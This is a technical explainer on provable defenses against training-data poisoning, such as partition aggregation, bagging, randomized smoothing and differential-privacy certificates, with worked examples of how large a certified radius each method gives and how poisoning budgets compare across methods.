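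Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, measured how much this pessimism can weaken the certificate when the attacker only changes labels. They studied extremely wide networks, whose training has a simple mathematical description in the limit of infinite width. For each model they calculated how many labels an attacker would have to flip to change its vote, then found the fewest flips that would overturn the ensemble's prediction. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with ten shards, they certified a median of 219 label flips, while counting votes alone can certify at most five. With 1,000 shards their median was 173. As the number of shards grew, their certificate approached the one from counting votes, because a model trained on very few examples often does change its vote after a single flip.

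When only the votes count, using more shards allows larger radii but leaves each model less data to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracy of Levine and Feizi's individual models fell from 56% with 50 shards to 35% with 250. The problem is worse when data is scarce. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) examines networks that classify items partly by the links between them. On Cora-ML, a collection of research papers linked by citations, dividing the links among more than about 30 shards made the ensemble less accurate than a network that ignored links.

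### When only the labels are suspect

Sometimes a developer can trust the images but not their labels, for instance after paying strangers to label them. For this case, Levine and Feizi propose SS-DPA, a semi-supervised version of DPA in which each model can learn from all the images but uses only the labels in its own shard.

SS-DPA sorts all the images by their pixel values and assigns them to the shards in turn, which makes the shards almost equal in size. The assignment depends only on the images, which the attacker can't change, so flipping a label never moves an example to another shard, and one flip affects at most one vote. The radius formula stays the same, but the radius is now measured in label flips.

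Training $k$ models on the full set of images would take a lot of compute, so Levine and Feizi train one network on all the images without labels, for example by having it predict how far an image has been rotated. All $k$ classifiers use this network's internal features as input, so each has much less to learn from its few labels. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, the classifiers' average accuracy was 76%, compared with 23% for the models in ordinary DPA.

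An extreme case shows how much trusted images can help. To tell handwritten ones from sevens, Levine and Feizi grouped 13,007 training images into two clusters without using labels, then gave each image its own shard, so each model had a single label. A model whose image is labeled "7" classifies every image in the same cluster as a seven and every image in the other cluster as a one. The ensemble reached 95.5% accuracy, and every prediction had a certified radius of 5,952 flips, or almost 46% of the labels. This works because images of the two digits form separate clusters even without labels, which isn't true of the classes in most classification problems.

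### Finite Aggregation: overlapping training sets

In DPA, each example influences one model. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) showed in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that letting each example influence several models can make the ensemble safer.

Finite Aggregation first hashes the training set into $kd$ small buckets. It then copies each bucket into $d$ of $kd$ training subsets, following a fixed pattern, and trains one model on each subset. Each subset contains $d$ buckets, or about $1/k$ of the data, as a DPA shard does. A poisoned example reaches $d$ of the $kd$ models, the same share as in DPA. With $d=1$ the two methods are identical.

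The improvement comes from knowing which models share a bucket. Suppose that of the $d$ models trained on bucket $j$, $a_j$ vote for the winner and $b_j$ for the runner-up. At worst, poison in this bucket makes all $d$ of them vote for the runner-up. The winner then loses $a_j$ votes and the runner-up gains $d-b_j$, so the gap narrows by at most

$$d+a_j-b_j$$

This reaches $2d$, the equivalent of DPA's worst case, only if all $d$ models had voted for the winner. To certify a radius of $r$, the method adds the $r$ largest of these values and checks that the total does not exceed the gap, with a correction for ties. It repeats the check for every class other than the winner.

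Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat. In DPA, three of six models vote "cat", and "dog", "deer" and "bird" get one vote each. One poisoned example can turn a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote, tying them at two each. In Finite Aggregation with $d=2$, the votes of 12 models split 6, 2, 2 and 2. If no bucket feeds two models that both vote "cat", one poisoned example can remove at most one "cat" vote while adding two for "dog", so "cat" still wins 5 to 4.

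In tests, Finite Aggregation's certified accuracy exceeded DPA's by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Accuracy without an attack stayed about the same. But the developer has to train $d$ times as many models, and the largest gains came with $d=32$. As $d$ grows without limit, the method turns into voting over random subsets of the data.

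### Run-Off Election: a second round

DPA counts only each model's vote and ignores its scores for the other classes. In the example with 250 shards, 30 models vote for neither of the top two classes, but each still scores one of those two higher than the other. Run-Off Election, by Rezaei and colleagues, uses these scores. The first round picks the two classes with the most votes. In the second round, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

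Call the winner A and the runner-up B, and suppose that the other 30 models all voted for a third class, C. Ties go to A first, then to B. If 22 of the 30 prefer A to B, A wins the run-off by 172 to 78, and an attacker needs 48 poisoned examples to reverse that result, compared with 41 for the simple vote.

The attacker also has ways to interfere with the first round, and the certificate has to cover them:

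- The attacker can knock A out before the run-off by moving both B and C ahead of it. This takes 68 poisoned examples, for instance by moving 54 of A's votes to C and 14 to B.
- The attacker can lift C past B in the first round and then have C beat A in the run-off. If B's 70 models are evenly split between A and C, A leads C by 185 to 65, and this route takes at least 61.

The shortest route takes 48, so the certified radius is 47, compared with 40 for the simple vote. But the run-off can also lower the radius. If all 70 of B's models preferred C to A, A would lead C by only 150 to 100. The lower bound for the route through C would then fall to 26, and the certified radius to 25.

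On average, the gains outweighed such cases when the attacker had a large budget. Rezaei and colleagues report that the run-off raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on GTSRB. The run-off requires no additional training, and at some larger attack budgets it beat Finite Aggregation with 32 times less training. Accuracy without an attack dropped slightly, because models that recognize neither of the top two classes well now help choose between them. Developers can also combine the two methods, since Finite Aggregation changes the training subsets and the run-off changes how the models vote.

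Rezaei and colleagues also tested a simpler way to use more computation. They trained several models on each shard with different seeds, averaged their scores, and counted the result as one vote. The proof is the same as for DPA. With 50 shards and a budget of 20 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 19% for plain DPA to 26% with 16 models per shard and 47% with 32. The second increase is surprisingly large, since averaging more models usually brings diminishing returns.

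### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit on how much poison any defense can tolerate. Suppose that even the most data-efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to predict a given input accurately. The conjecture is that with a training set of $N$ examples, no defense can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones and stay accurate on that input. Here "about" means up to an unspecified constant factor.

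Intuitively, if an attacker has poisoned $N/n$ of the $N$ examples, a random sample of $n$ will contain one poisoned example on average, so a learner may not get enough clean data to learn the task.

If the conjecture is true, DPA is asymptotically optimal when its base model is the most data-efficient learner. With $n$ examples per shard, there are $N/n$ shards. If the winning class leads by a fixed share of the votes, the certified radius is a fixed fraction of $N/n$, which matches the conjectured limit up to a constant factor. In the example with 250 shards, the lead is 32% of the votes and the radius is 16% of the number of shards. In practice, nobody knows which learner is the most data-efficient.

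In practice, it helps to use models that learn more from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this with data augmentation, which means training on automatically altered copies of the images. Their CIFAR-10 models then needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so they could double the number of shards. At similar certified accuracy, DPA tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned examples on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on GTSRB.

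A defense based on nearest neighbors seemed to tolerate much more poison than DPA, which would make it an exception to the conjecture. It compared images using hand-designed features, which already contain knowledge about images. When DPA's base models used the same features, DPA performed about as well. This fits the conjecture, although a few experiments can't establish a limit on all possible defenses.

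### What is proved

The certificates for DPA, SS-DPA, Finite Aggregation and Run-Off Election are theorems that don't depend on the conjecture. The conjecture has been proved only for special cases. In one, which Wang and colleagues call instance memorization, there are $m$ equally common inputs with unrelated labels. A learner has to see an input to know its label, which takes about $m$ examples. Each input appears about $N/m$ times in a training set of size $N$, so an attacker who changes that many examples controls everything the learner can find out about that input's label. In the other case, each class has exactly one input, and the learner has to work out which label belongs to which input.

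The proof is less complete for a third case, in which each class forms a round cloud of points. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner needs at least a certain number of examples, and that poisoning a matching share of the data defeats any defense. The conjecture also requires that a good learner not need many more examples than that.

The conjecture needs some restriction on label noise. Consider a coin that lands heads 51% of the time, where the task is to say which side is more likely. A learner needs about 1,100 tosses to be right three times out of four. With a million tosses, the conjectured limit is roughly 900 poisoned tosses, times a constant. But a million tosses contain about 510,000 heads and 490,000 tails, so an attacker would have to delete about 20,000 heads to overturn a simple majority count. This discrepancy grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so no single constant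 works for every coin. The example does not count against DPA, which does well here if each shard holds a single toss.

Learning theory offers a related result with a full proof. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (2021) established that learning remains possible if the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set, and can fail if it grows in proportion. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, then found the best achievable error when an attacker replaces a fraction $\eta$ of the examples and knows which input the learner will face. For two-class problems in which some rule in a known collection makes no errors, the best error is proportional to

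$$d\,\eta$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the collection of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Without poisoning, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $d/\varepsilon$ examples in the worst case. With poisoning, the same error is possible if the attacker controls no more than about $\varepsilon/d$ of the data. The two quantities are inverses, as the conjecture predicts. Hanneke and colleagues achieve this error by splitting the data into about $7\eta N$ groups, training a model on each and taking a majority vote, so in this setting voting over separate parts is provably optimal up to a constant. Their result concerns average error on the hardest data distributions, while the conjecture covers every task and every input.

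In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved that when no rule fits the data perfectly, as with noisy labels, the best achievable error exceeds that of the best rule by about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Only a learner that makes random choices can guarantee this, and the guarantee holds even if the attacker sees those choices. Against a deterministic learner, such as DPA with its fixed hash and seeds, an attacker can push the error close to 100% on some distributions with a small amount of poison. DPA's certificates remain valid on such data, but the votes may be too close to certify much.

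## How does randomizing the training set certify a prediction?

DPA fixes in advance which examples each model trains on. Smoothing over training sets instead chooses the examples at random or adds random noise to the data. The developer trains many models, each on a newly randomized training set, and records how often they predict each class for a given input. The smoothed classifier outputs the most likely class. An attacker can change this output only by shifting the class probabilities, and the randomness limits how far a few poisoned examples can shift them.

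### Why the probabilities can't move far

Suppose a task has two classes, 0 and 1, and the developer flips each training label with probability 0.3 before training. Let $D'$ be a training set that differs from $D$ in one label. The noise can turn either set into any labeling, but with different probabilities. If a noisy set matches $D'$ on the label where the two sets differ, that label was flipped if the noisy set came from $D$ (probability 0.3) and left unchanged if it came from $D'$ (probability 0.7). The other noisy labels have the same probability under both sets, so no noisy set is more than 7/3 times as likely under $D'$ as under $D$.

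The same factor limits the change in the prediction, because a noisy training set leads to the same model whether it came from $D$ or $D'$, and the probability of a class is the total probability of the noisy sets that lead to it. If the losing class has probability 10%, one poisoned label can raise it to at most 23%, and the other class still wins. For two poisoned labels the limit is 54%, so this argument gives a certified radius of 1.

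In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) stated the principle in a general form that does not depend on how the model learns. They treated training a model and predicting the label of one input as a single function of the training set, and smoothed that function. Earlier work had smoothed only a trained model's response to its input.

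### Flipping labels at random

For label flips, Rosenfeld and colleagues derive a simple formula. Let $q$ be the probability of flipping each label, with $q<1/2$, and let $p$ be the probability of the winning class. The prediction can't change if the attacker flips at most $r$ labels, where

$$r\le\frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The denominator measures how much one poisoned label changes the distribution of noisy training sets. More noise makes the denominator smaller, which allows a larger radius for the same $p$. But models trained on noisier labels agree less often, which lowers $p$.

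A large radius requires $p$ to be extremely close to 1. With $q=0.3$ and $p=0.99$, the formula certifies four flips. Certifying 100 flips requires the losing class to have a probability below about $10^{-30}$. A developer could never establish that by training models and counting their predictions. If 1,000 models all agreed, the developer could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the losing class has a probability below 0.7%.

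Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore restrict the model so that they can bound the probability without training on noisy data. They turn each input into a fixed list of features, for example with a network trained without the suspect labels, and fit a linear classifier to these features by least squares. The classifier's score for a new input is then a weighted sum of the training labels, $\sum_i\alpha_i y_i$. The weights $\alpha_i$ depend only on the features, so an attacker who changes labels can't affect them. The prediction is class 1 if the score is at least 1/2.

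With random flips, each label becomes an independent random quantity $\tilde y_i$, and the Chernoff inequality, a standard tool for sums of such quantities, gives

$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i\alpha_i\tilde y_i\le\tfrac12\Big]\;\le\;\min_{t>0}\;e^{t/2}\prod_i\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\alpha_i\tilde y_i}\big]$$

The left side is essentially the probability of predicting class 0. Each factor on the right is an average of two known values, so a program only has to search for the best $t$. The computation for each prediction grows linearly with the number of training examples, and the certificate holds with certainty. Replacing the formula for $r$ with a slower combinatorial calculation certifies about twice as many flips for the same $p$.

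On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training pictures of dogs and fish, Rosenfeld and colleagues could change more than 99% of an undefended model's test predictions by flipping at most 23 training labels for each prediction. Their smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3% at 23 flips. Because it used very little noise ($q=0.0001$), the formula above requires a losing probability of about $10^{-184}$ to certify 23 flips, and they needed a high-precision arithmetic library for numbers this small. On CIFAR-10, their certified accuracy was 50% at 175 flips. Levine and Feizi later reached 50% at 392 flips with SS-DPA.

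Smoothing works with any learning algorithm, including a deep network, if the developer is willing to train many models. Only the closed-form calculation is limited to linear models and label flips. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same principle for continuous changes to pixels, which is how RAB, a defense against backdoors, uses it. The choice of noise determines which attacks the proof covers. Random sampling protects against an attacker who inserts new examples, but noise on the labels or pixels of existing examples does not.

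### Bagging

Bagging is an old method for improving accuracy. The developer draws many random samples, or bags, from the training set, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that bagging also limits the effect of poisoning, because a small bag will usually contain no poisoned examples.

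Suppose the training set has 50,000 examples, each bag contains 100 drawn with replacement, and the attacker has replaced 50 examples with anything they like. Each draw misses the replaced examples with probability 0.999, so a bag avoids all of them with probability

$$0.999^{100}\approx0.905$$

The other 9.5% of bags contain at least one. As in DPA, the worst case is that all of these votes move from the winner to the runner-up, so the gap between their probabilities shrinks by twice that share, or 0.19. A gap larger than that is enough to certify the prediction. For $r$ replacements in a training set of size $N$, with bags of size $s$, the condition is

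$$p_1-p_2>2\left(1-\left(1-\frac rN\right)^s\right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the winner and the runner-up. If they are 0.60 and 0.28, the certified radius is 87 replacements.

For replacements, the theorem of Jia and colleagues gives this same condition, apart from a negligible rounding term. They also prove that it is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger radius from these probabilities without assuming something about the learning algorithm. The required gap falls below 0.19 if the attacker can only insert or only delete examples. Against 50 insertions, a gap of 0.105 is enough. About 9.5% of the new bags contain an inserted example, but votes from the rest keep the same proportions as before, so the attacker can't take all the lost votes from the winner. Against 50 deletions, the required gap is 0.095, because the attacker can make some bags impossible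 but can't change the votes from the others.

Bag size controls the same tradeoff as the number of shards in DPA. Larger bags produce more accurate models but are more likely to contain poison. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on bags of 100 images and reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 arbitrary changes. On CIFAR-10, they greatly improved the results by starting from the features of a network already trained on other images, although the proof then assumes nobody poisoned that network.

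### The price of estimating probabilities

The worked example has $50{,}000^{100}$ possible sequences of draws, so nobody can compute the exact vote probabilities. Instead, the developer trains a limited number of models on random bags and calculates how far the true probabilities could plausibly be from the observed vote shares, so the certificate holds only with a stated level of confidence.

This can greatly reduce the radius. Suppose 600 of 1,000 models vote for the winner and 280 for the runner-up. Jia and colleagues certify 10,000 test images at once and allow a 0.1% chance that any certificate is wrong. They divide this allowance among the images and the ten classes, which leaves an error probability of $10^{-8}$ for each limit. At that level, the winner's true probability could be as low as 0.511 and the runner-up's as high as 0.364. The reliable gap is therefore 0.147 instead of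 0.32, and the certified radius falls from 87 to 38. If 10,000 models voted in the same proportions, the radius would be about 71. When the two limits overlap, the method abstains.

Dividing the error allowance among inputs works for a fixed test set, but a deployed system may receive any number of inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that the chance of an error then grows with each one. At 99.9% confidence per prediction, a million inputs could produce about 1,000 invalid certificates on average.

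### Bagging, DPA and Finite Aggregation

Bagging and DPA both rely on poison reaching only a minority of the models. With the same amount of data per model, poison can reach a similar share of the models in either method. Levine and Feizi consider 200 flipped labels among 60,000, with 50 labels per model. If each model gets an independent random subset, the poison reaches 15.4% of the models on average. With separate shards, it reaches at most 16.7%. The numbers are close because two flipped labels rarely land in the same random subset. DPA's limit is slightly worse, but it doesn't have to estimate vote probabilities, because its finite set of models is the whole classifier. It does need deterministic training, whereas bagging can treat randomness in training as part of the vote probabilities.

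A developer could also draw one fixed set of bags and treat the resulting models as the whole classifier, but some examples would then influence too many models. With 1,000 bags of 100 drawn from 50,000 examples, the average example appears in two bags, but about 55 examples appear in eight or more. An attacker who knows the bags can replace 50 of these examples and affect roughly a third of the models, instead of the 9.5% calculated above.

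In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) use an integer program to find the largest number of test predictions that a single attack on such a fixed ensemble can change. The attacker must use the same poisoned dataset for every test input. Solving the program exactly is NP-hard, so they split the test set into groups and accept a looser bound.

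They also propose hash bagging, which limits how many bags each training example can appear in. In the case above, one hash function would divide the data into 500 shards of about 100 examples, as DPA does, and a second would divide the same data into 500 different shards. Each example then appears in exactly two of the 1,000 training sets, so 50 insertions or deletions affect at most 100 models.

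Finite Aggregation becomes voting over random subsets as the reuse of examples grows without limit. In that limit, each example enters each subset independently with probability $1/k$, and the classifier is the same as one of the schemes in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020). Wang and colleagues extend their certificate to this case. It is finer than the bagging certificate, which uses only the overall gap and not the votes of the models that share an example. But it would require training on every possible subset, so Finite Aggregation serves as a version that a developer can compute.

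Wang and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, DPA certified about 46% of test images at a budget of 10 and 34% at a budget of 20, while methods that vote over random subsets stayed below 40% and 25%. They attribute part of the difference to sampling error and the coarser certificate. However, the experiments also used different networks, and the random methods certify against a somewhat broader range of attacks.

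### Certificates from differential privacy

The limit that differential privacy puts on the influence of any one person's data also restricts a poisoner. A randomized training method $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

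Random label flipping satisfies this for changes to a label, with $\delta=0$ and $e^\varepsilon=7/3$ in the example above. DP-SGD, the usual method for neural networks, protects whole examples. At each step it picks a random batch, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, consider an attacker who wants to reduce a nonnegative cost, such as the distance between the trained model and one the attacker has chosen. If $\delta=0$ and the attacker changes $r$ examples, the expected cost can't fall below $e^{-r\varepsilon}$ times its value on clean data. This guarantee weakens quickly as $r$ grows. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten poisoned examples can't reduce the expected cost below 37% of its clean value, but the limit for 50 is 0.7%. In the paper's experiments, the attacks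 did less damage than the bound allows, so either the attacks were too weak or the bound is loose.

This theorem limits an average, but the same definition can certify a single prediction. After $r$ changes, the winner's probability is at least $e^{-r\varepsilon}p_1$ and the runner-up's is at most $e^{r\varepsilon}p_2$. The winner therefore stays ahead if

$$r<\frac{\log(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}$$

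With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.05$, this certifies 14 changes.

Jia and colleagues compared bagging with the privacy bound from Ma and colleagues on handwritten ones and sevens. At 50 poisoned examples, certified accuracy was 96.95% for bagging and essentially zero for the privacy bound. The private models used $\varepsilon=0.3$, so the bound multiplied their accuracy by at most $e^{-15}$, or about 0.0000003. The private models also took longer to train, because each used the full training set instead of a small bag.

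A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ describes a training method only roughly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole privacy profile, a curve $\delta(\varepsilon)$ that gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. Here the curve describes the full attack of $r$ changes, so there is no need to multiply up a guarantee for one change. The prediction is certified if

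$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)+\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)>1$$

The first term is a lower limit on the winner's probability after the attack. The second is a lower limit on the probability that a model does not predict the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead.

Bagging and DPA fit the same formula. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ in both terms gives the condition $p_1-p_2>2\delta(0)$. In the bagging example, $\delta(0)$ is 0.095, the share of bags that contain a replaced example, so the required gap is again 0.19. DPA can be treated as picking one of the $k$ models at random. After $r$ insertions or deletions, the chance of picking an affected model is at most $r/k$, and the condition becomes DPA's requirement on the vote gap, apart from ties.

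For DP-SGD, the paper calculates a separate profile for every combination of additions and removals that makes up the budget, which gives tighter results than using one profile for all combinations. It also corrects an earlier analysis that ignored how several poisoned examples together can push a gradient further than one can. Its certificate is the best possible if nothing is known about the models beyond their vote probabilities. But the developer still has to estimate those probabilities by training many models on the full dataset, and DP-SGD's noise can make each model less accurate.

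## Does the same poisoning budget mean the same thing in each certificate?

A certified radius of 10 can refer to ten insertions and deletions, ten replaced examples, ten flipped labels or ten altered examples in every batch. To compare two certificates, a developer first has to express the same attack in the units of each.

### One attack in different units

Suppose an attacker replaces ten training images with ten others and chooses their labels. DPA counts each replacement as a deletion and an insertion, so the attack uses 20 units of the budget and can affect up to 20 shards. Only adding ten images uses 10 units.

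Levine and Feizi also count a flipped label as two units, one for removing the original example and one for inserting the relabeled copy. But their hash uses only the pixel values, so the relabeled image stays in its shard and ten flips can change at most ten votes. With this hash, a DPA radius of 10 covers ten label flips, even though the theorem guarantees only five.

SS-DPA and the label-smoothing method of Rosenfeld and colleagues count the labels on which two training sets differ, so ten flips count as 10. Neither covers replaced images. Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their certificate also applies to attacks that alter an image and keep its label, since after either kind of change the image and label no longer match. Their proof does not support this, because it treats the images' features as fixed, and altering an image changes the weights that the classifier gives to the training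 labels.

| Certificate | Unit of the budget | Ten examples replaced | Ten labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | Insertion or deletion | 20 | 20 (10 if the hash ignores labels) |
| SS-DPA | Label flip | Not covered | 10 |
| Label smoothing (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | Label flip | Not covered | 10 |
| Bagging | Replacement, insertion or deletion | 10 | 10 |
| AGT, bounded attacker | Slightly altered example, per batch | Covered only if each change is small enough | 10 per batch |
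| AGT, unbounded attacker | Replaced example, per batch | 10 per batch | 10 per batch |
| Exact certification (Sosnin and colleagues) | Altered example in the whole dataset | 10 | 10 |

None of these units counts a trigger that the attacker adds to the test input. Exact certification also requires replacement examples to lie within a fixed range. For images, this requirement does not restrict the attacker, because the range can include every possible pixel value.

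### Counting per batch

Because AGT's budget applies to each batch, a certificate for $n=10$ covers every attack on ten examples in the dataset. It also covers many larger attacks, provided that no batch contains more than ten poisoned examples.

In one experiment, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network on about two million records of household electricity use, in a single pass of about 205 batches with 10,000 records each. A certificate for $n=100$ covers an attack on 20,500 records, or 1% of the data, if no batch contains more than 100 of them. But it doesn't cover an attack that puts 101 altered records in the same batch. A developer who doesn't know how the altered records are spread across batches can therefore claim protection against only 100 of them, about 0.005% of the data.

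If the attacker can't predict the order of the data, the developer can claim protection against more poisoned examples. Sosnin and colleagues suggest calculating the probability that some batch contains more than $n$ poisoned examples. Suppose the attacker alters 10,000 of the electricity records and the developer then shuffles them. The average batch contains 49 altered records, and the chance that any batch contains more than 100 is below one in a million. The certificate for $n=100$ therefore almost certainly covers the attack, but the guarantee is now probabilistic.

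The two ways of counting match when each batch contains the whole training set, as in AGT's MNIST experiments. Even then, AGT lets the attacker choose different examples at each step. Exact certification fixes the attacker's choice for the entire training run by using a single yes-or-no variable per example.

### Small changes to every example

Suppose the attacker changes one pixel in every training image by the smallest possible step. For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, this counts as 100,000 units in DPA, while the largest possible radius with 250 shards is 125. Every shard contains altered images, and the proof assumes the attacker controls the vote of any model trained on an altered shard, so the certificate doesn't cover this attack. Using more shards doesn't help, because each would still contain altered images. Bagging fails for the same reason.

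If $n$ equals the batch size, the attacker may alter every example, but AGT can still give a bound as long as $\epsilon$ and $\nu$ limit the size of each change. SEMax then adds up the possible effects of all the examples in the batch instead of only the largest few. The sum is finite because each effect is finite, and it shrinks as $\epsilon$ and $\nu$ shrink.

Sosnin and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on the electricity data. Their bound on the average squared error was still informative when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 records in every batch. FullCert always assumes that the attacker can slightly alter every record.

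Smoothing with random noise on the pixels also covers this attacker, but it measures the budget as the Euclidean length of the change across all the pixels in the training set. The largest such certificate that Levine and Feizi found for MNIST ones and sevens, a set of 13,007 images, covers changes of length up to 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could use this budget to turn four black pixels white in the entire dataset, or to shift every pixel of every image by about 0.0006.

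Voting has the advantage when an attacker can replace a few examples with anything, because it needs no gradient clipping.

### Inserting and deleting in a fixed order

The 2024 paper on AGT is inconsistent about which changes an unbounded attacker can make. Sosnin and colleagues define this attacker as one who adds or removes up to $n$ examples, but their theorem is about batches in which the attacker substitutes up to $n$ examples. The 2025 paper defines the attack as replacement, in which the attacker removes and adds equal numbers of examples. Both papers assume that the data order stays fixed, and it isn't obvious what a fixed order means when the dataset gets longer or shorter.

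If an inserted example enlarges one batch and leaves the others unchanged, the bound for one substitution still holds. Suppose a batch has gradients of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for some parameter, and clipping limits each gradient to 5. Adding a gradient of 5 raises the average from 2.5 to 3. Deleting the gradient of 1 also gives 3. Replacing the 1 with a 5 gives 3.5, so the upper limit for a substitution also covers the insertion and the deletion. The same holds for any batch and any $n$, and for the lower limit.

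An insertion can also shift the rest of the data. If the program reads a file in order and cuts it into batches of equal size, an example inserted near the top pushes one example across every later batch boundary, so each later batch loses one example and gains another. This breaks the fixed-order assumption as stated, but AGT's bounds for $n=1$ still hold because they allow one arbitrary substitution in every batch. They hold only if the number of training steps stays the same and the attacker is the unbounded one, since the example that moves into a batch may be very different from the one that leaves. Exact certification with a budget of 1 does not cover this case, because it allows only one substitution in the whole dataset.

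Neither argument works if the program shuffles the data with a random seed. Adding one example to the list usually makes the same seed produce a completely different order, so almost every batch changes entirely. DPA avoids this problem because each example's shard depends only on the example itself.

A developer who suspects that someone has already inserted examples can use AGT's certificate for deletions. This certificate compares the trained model with one trained on the same batches without the inserted examples. Those batches may differ from the ones the program would have made from the clean data. When Sosnin and colleagues compared four kinds of attack on a small two-class problem, deletion gave the tightest bounds.

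### What has to stay the same

AGT, exact certification and DPA all fix the random seed, and a different seed may lead to a different prediction even without an attack. DPA also sorts each shard before training, so an attacker who can only reorder the dataset can't affect the ensemble, whereas AGT's proof does not cover such an attacker.

DPA gives the developer more freedom in how to train than AGT, whose hyperparameters can't depend on suspect data. In DPA, the developer could use a model's own shard to choose its learning rate, or stop training the model when its accuracy on a held-out part of the shard stops improving.

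### Predictions, accuracy and loss

DPA, bagging and label smoothing certify individual predictions, whereas many earlier defenses bounded average performance. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that average guarantees suit loan or parole decisions poorly, because an attacker could still change the outcome for a particular person.

AGT's parameter interval applies to every input, so AGT can certify more than individual predictions. It can bound the average loss on the training data, which matters if the attacker wants to stop the model from learning at all. It can also bound how often predictions fall outside a set of acceptable answers. Sosnin and colleagues give the example of a driving system that may mistake a lane marking for a person but not a person for a lane marking. Vote counts alone can't bound a loss that depends on the models' scores, because they record only which class each model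 chose.

AGT bounds an average by finding the worst case for each input separately and then averaging these worst cases. As with certified accuracy, the bound can reflect a combination of errors that no single poisoned model would make.

### Regression

In regression, the model predicts a number, such as a temperature or a price. AGT handles this directly. If the output for an input lies between $y_L$ and $y_U$ for all parameters in the interval, and the true value is $y$, the squared error is at most

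$$\max\{(y_L-y)^2,\,(y_U-y)^2\}$$

If the true temperature is 20 degrees and the outputs lie between 18 and 23, the squared error is at most 9. Sosnin and colleagues used this method on a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. They fine-tuned its last layers on a video with difficult lighting and assumed that an attacker could slightly change some of the recorded angles. The bound on the average error loosened as the number of altered angles grew, and how quickly it loosened depended strongly on how much the attacker could change each angle.

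Majority voting doesn't work here, because separately trained models will rarely predict exactly the same number. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, solve this by using the median of the models' predictions. To certify that the median stays at or below a limit $\xi$, they treat each prediction as a vote for "at most $\xi$" or "above $\xi$". With an odd number $T$ of models trained on separate shards, of which $m$ predict at most $\xi$, the certified radius is

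$$R=m-\left\lceil\frac T2\right\rceil$$

Suppose 251 models estimate the price of a house worth \$300,000, and the developer accepts errors of up to 15%. If 200 models predict at most \$345,000, the median does not exceed that limit after up to $200-126=74$ insertions or deletions. DPA's formula gives the same radius for a vote of 200 to 51. If 215 models predict at least \$255,000, the radius for the lower limit is 89. A certificate that covers both limits has the smaller radius, 74.

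This method finds how much poisoning a prediction can withstand before its error exceeds an acceptable limit, while AGT finds how large the error could become under a given poisoning budget. The median can also be bounded for a given budget. After 10 insertions or deletions, it must lie between the 116th and 136th of the 251 original predictions, sorted by size. But once the attacker can affect 126 models, the median can take any value.

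Hammoudeh and Lowd also certify predictions based on the median label of nearby training examples, and here the definition of "nearby" changes the radius. Suppose the prediction uses 251 labels, 200 of them at most $\xi$. If the model always uses the 251 nearest examples, each inserted example pushes another one out, and the radius is 74. If it uses every example within a fixed distance, an insertion adds a label without removing one. The radius is then

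$$R=2m-T-1=148$$

The attacker and the 251 labels are the same in both cases, but an insertion does about half as much damage in the second.

The kind of change also matters in the paper's experimental results. Hammoudeh and Lowd improve on simple vote counting by checking whether a model's prediction stays within the limit no matter which one of its training examples is removed. If it does, an attacker has to delete at least two examples to change that vote. If this held for all 200 models in the house example, the radius would rise from 74 to 149. The check requires training one extra model for each example in a shard. It covers only deletions, because nobody can try every example an attacker might insert.

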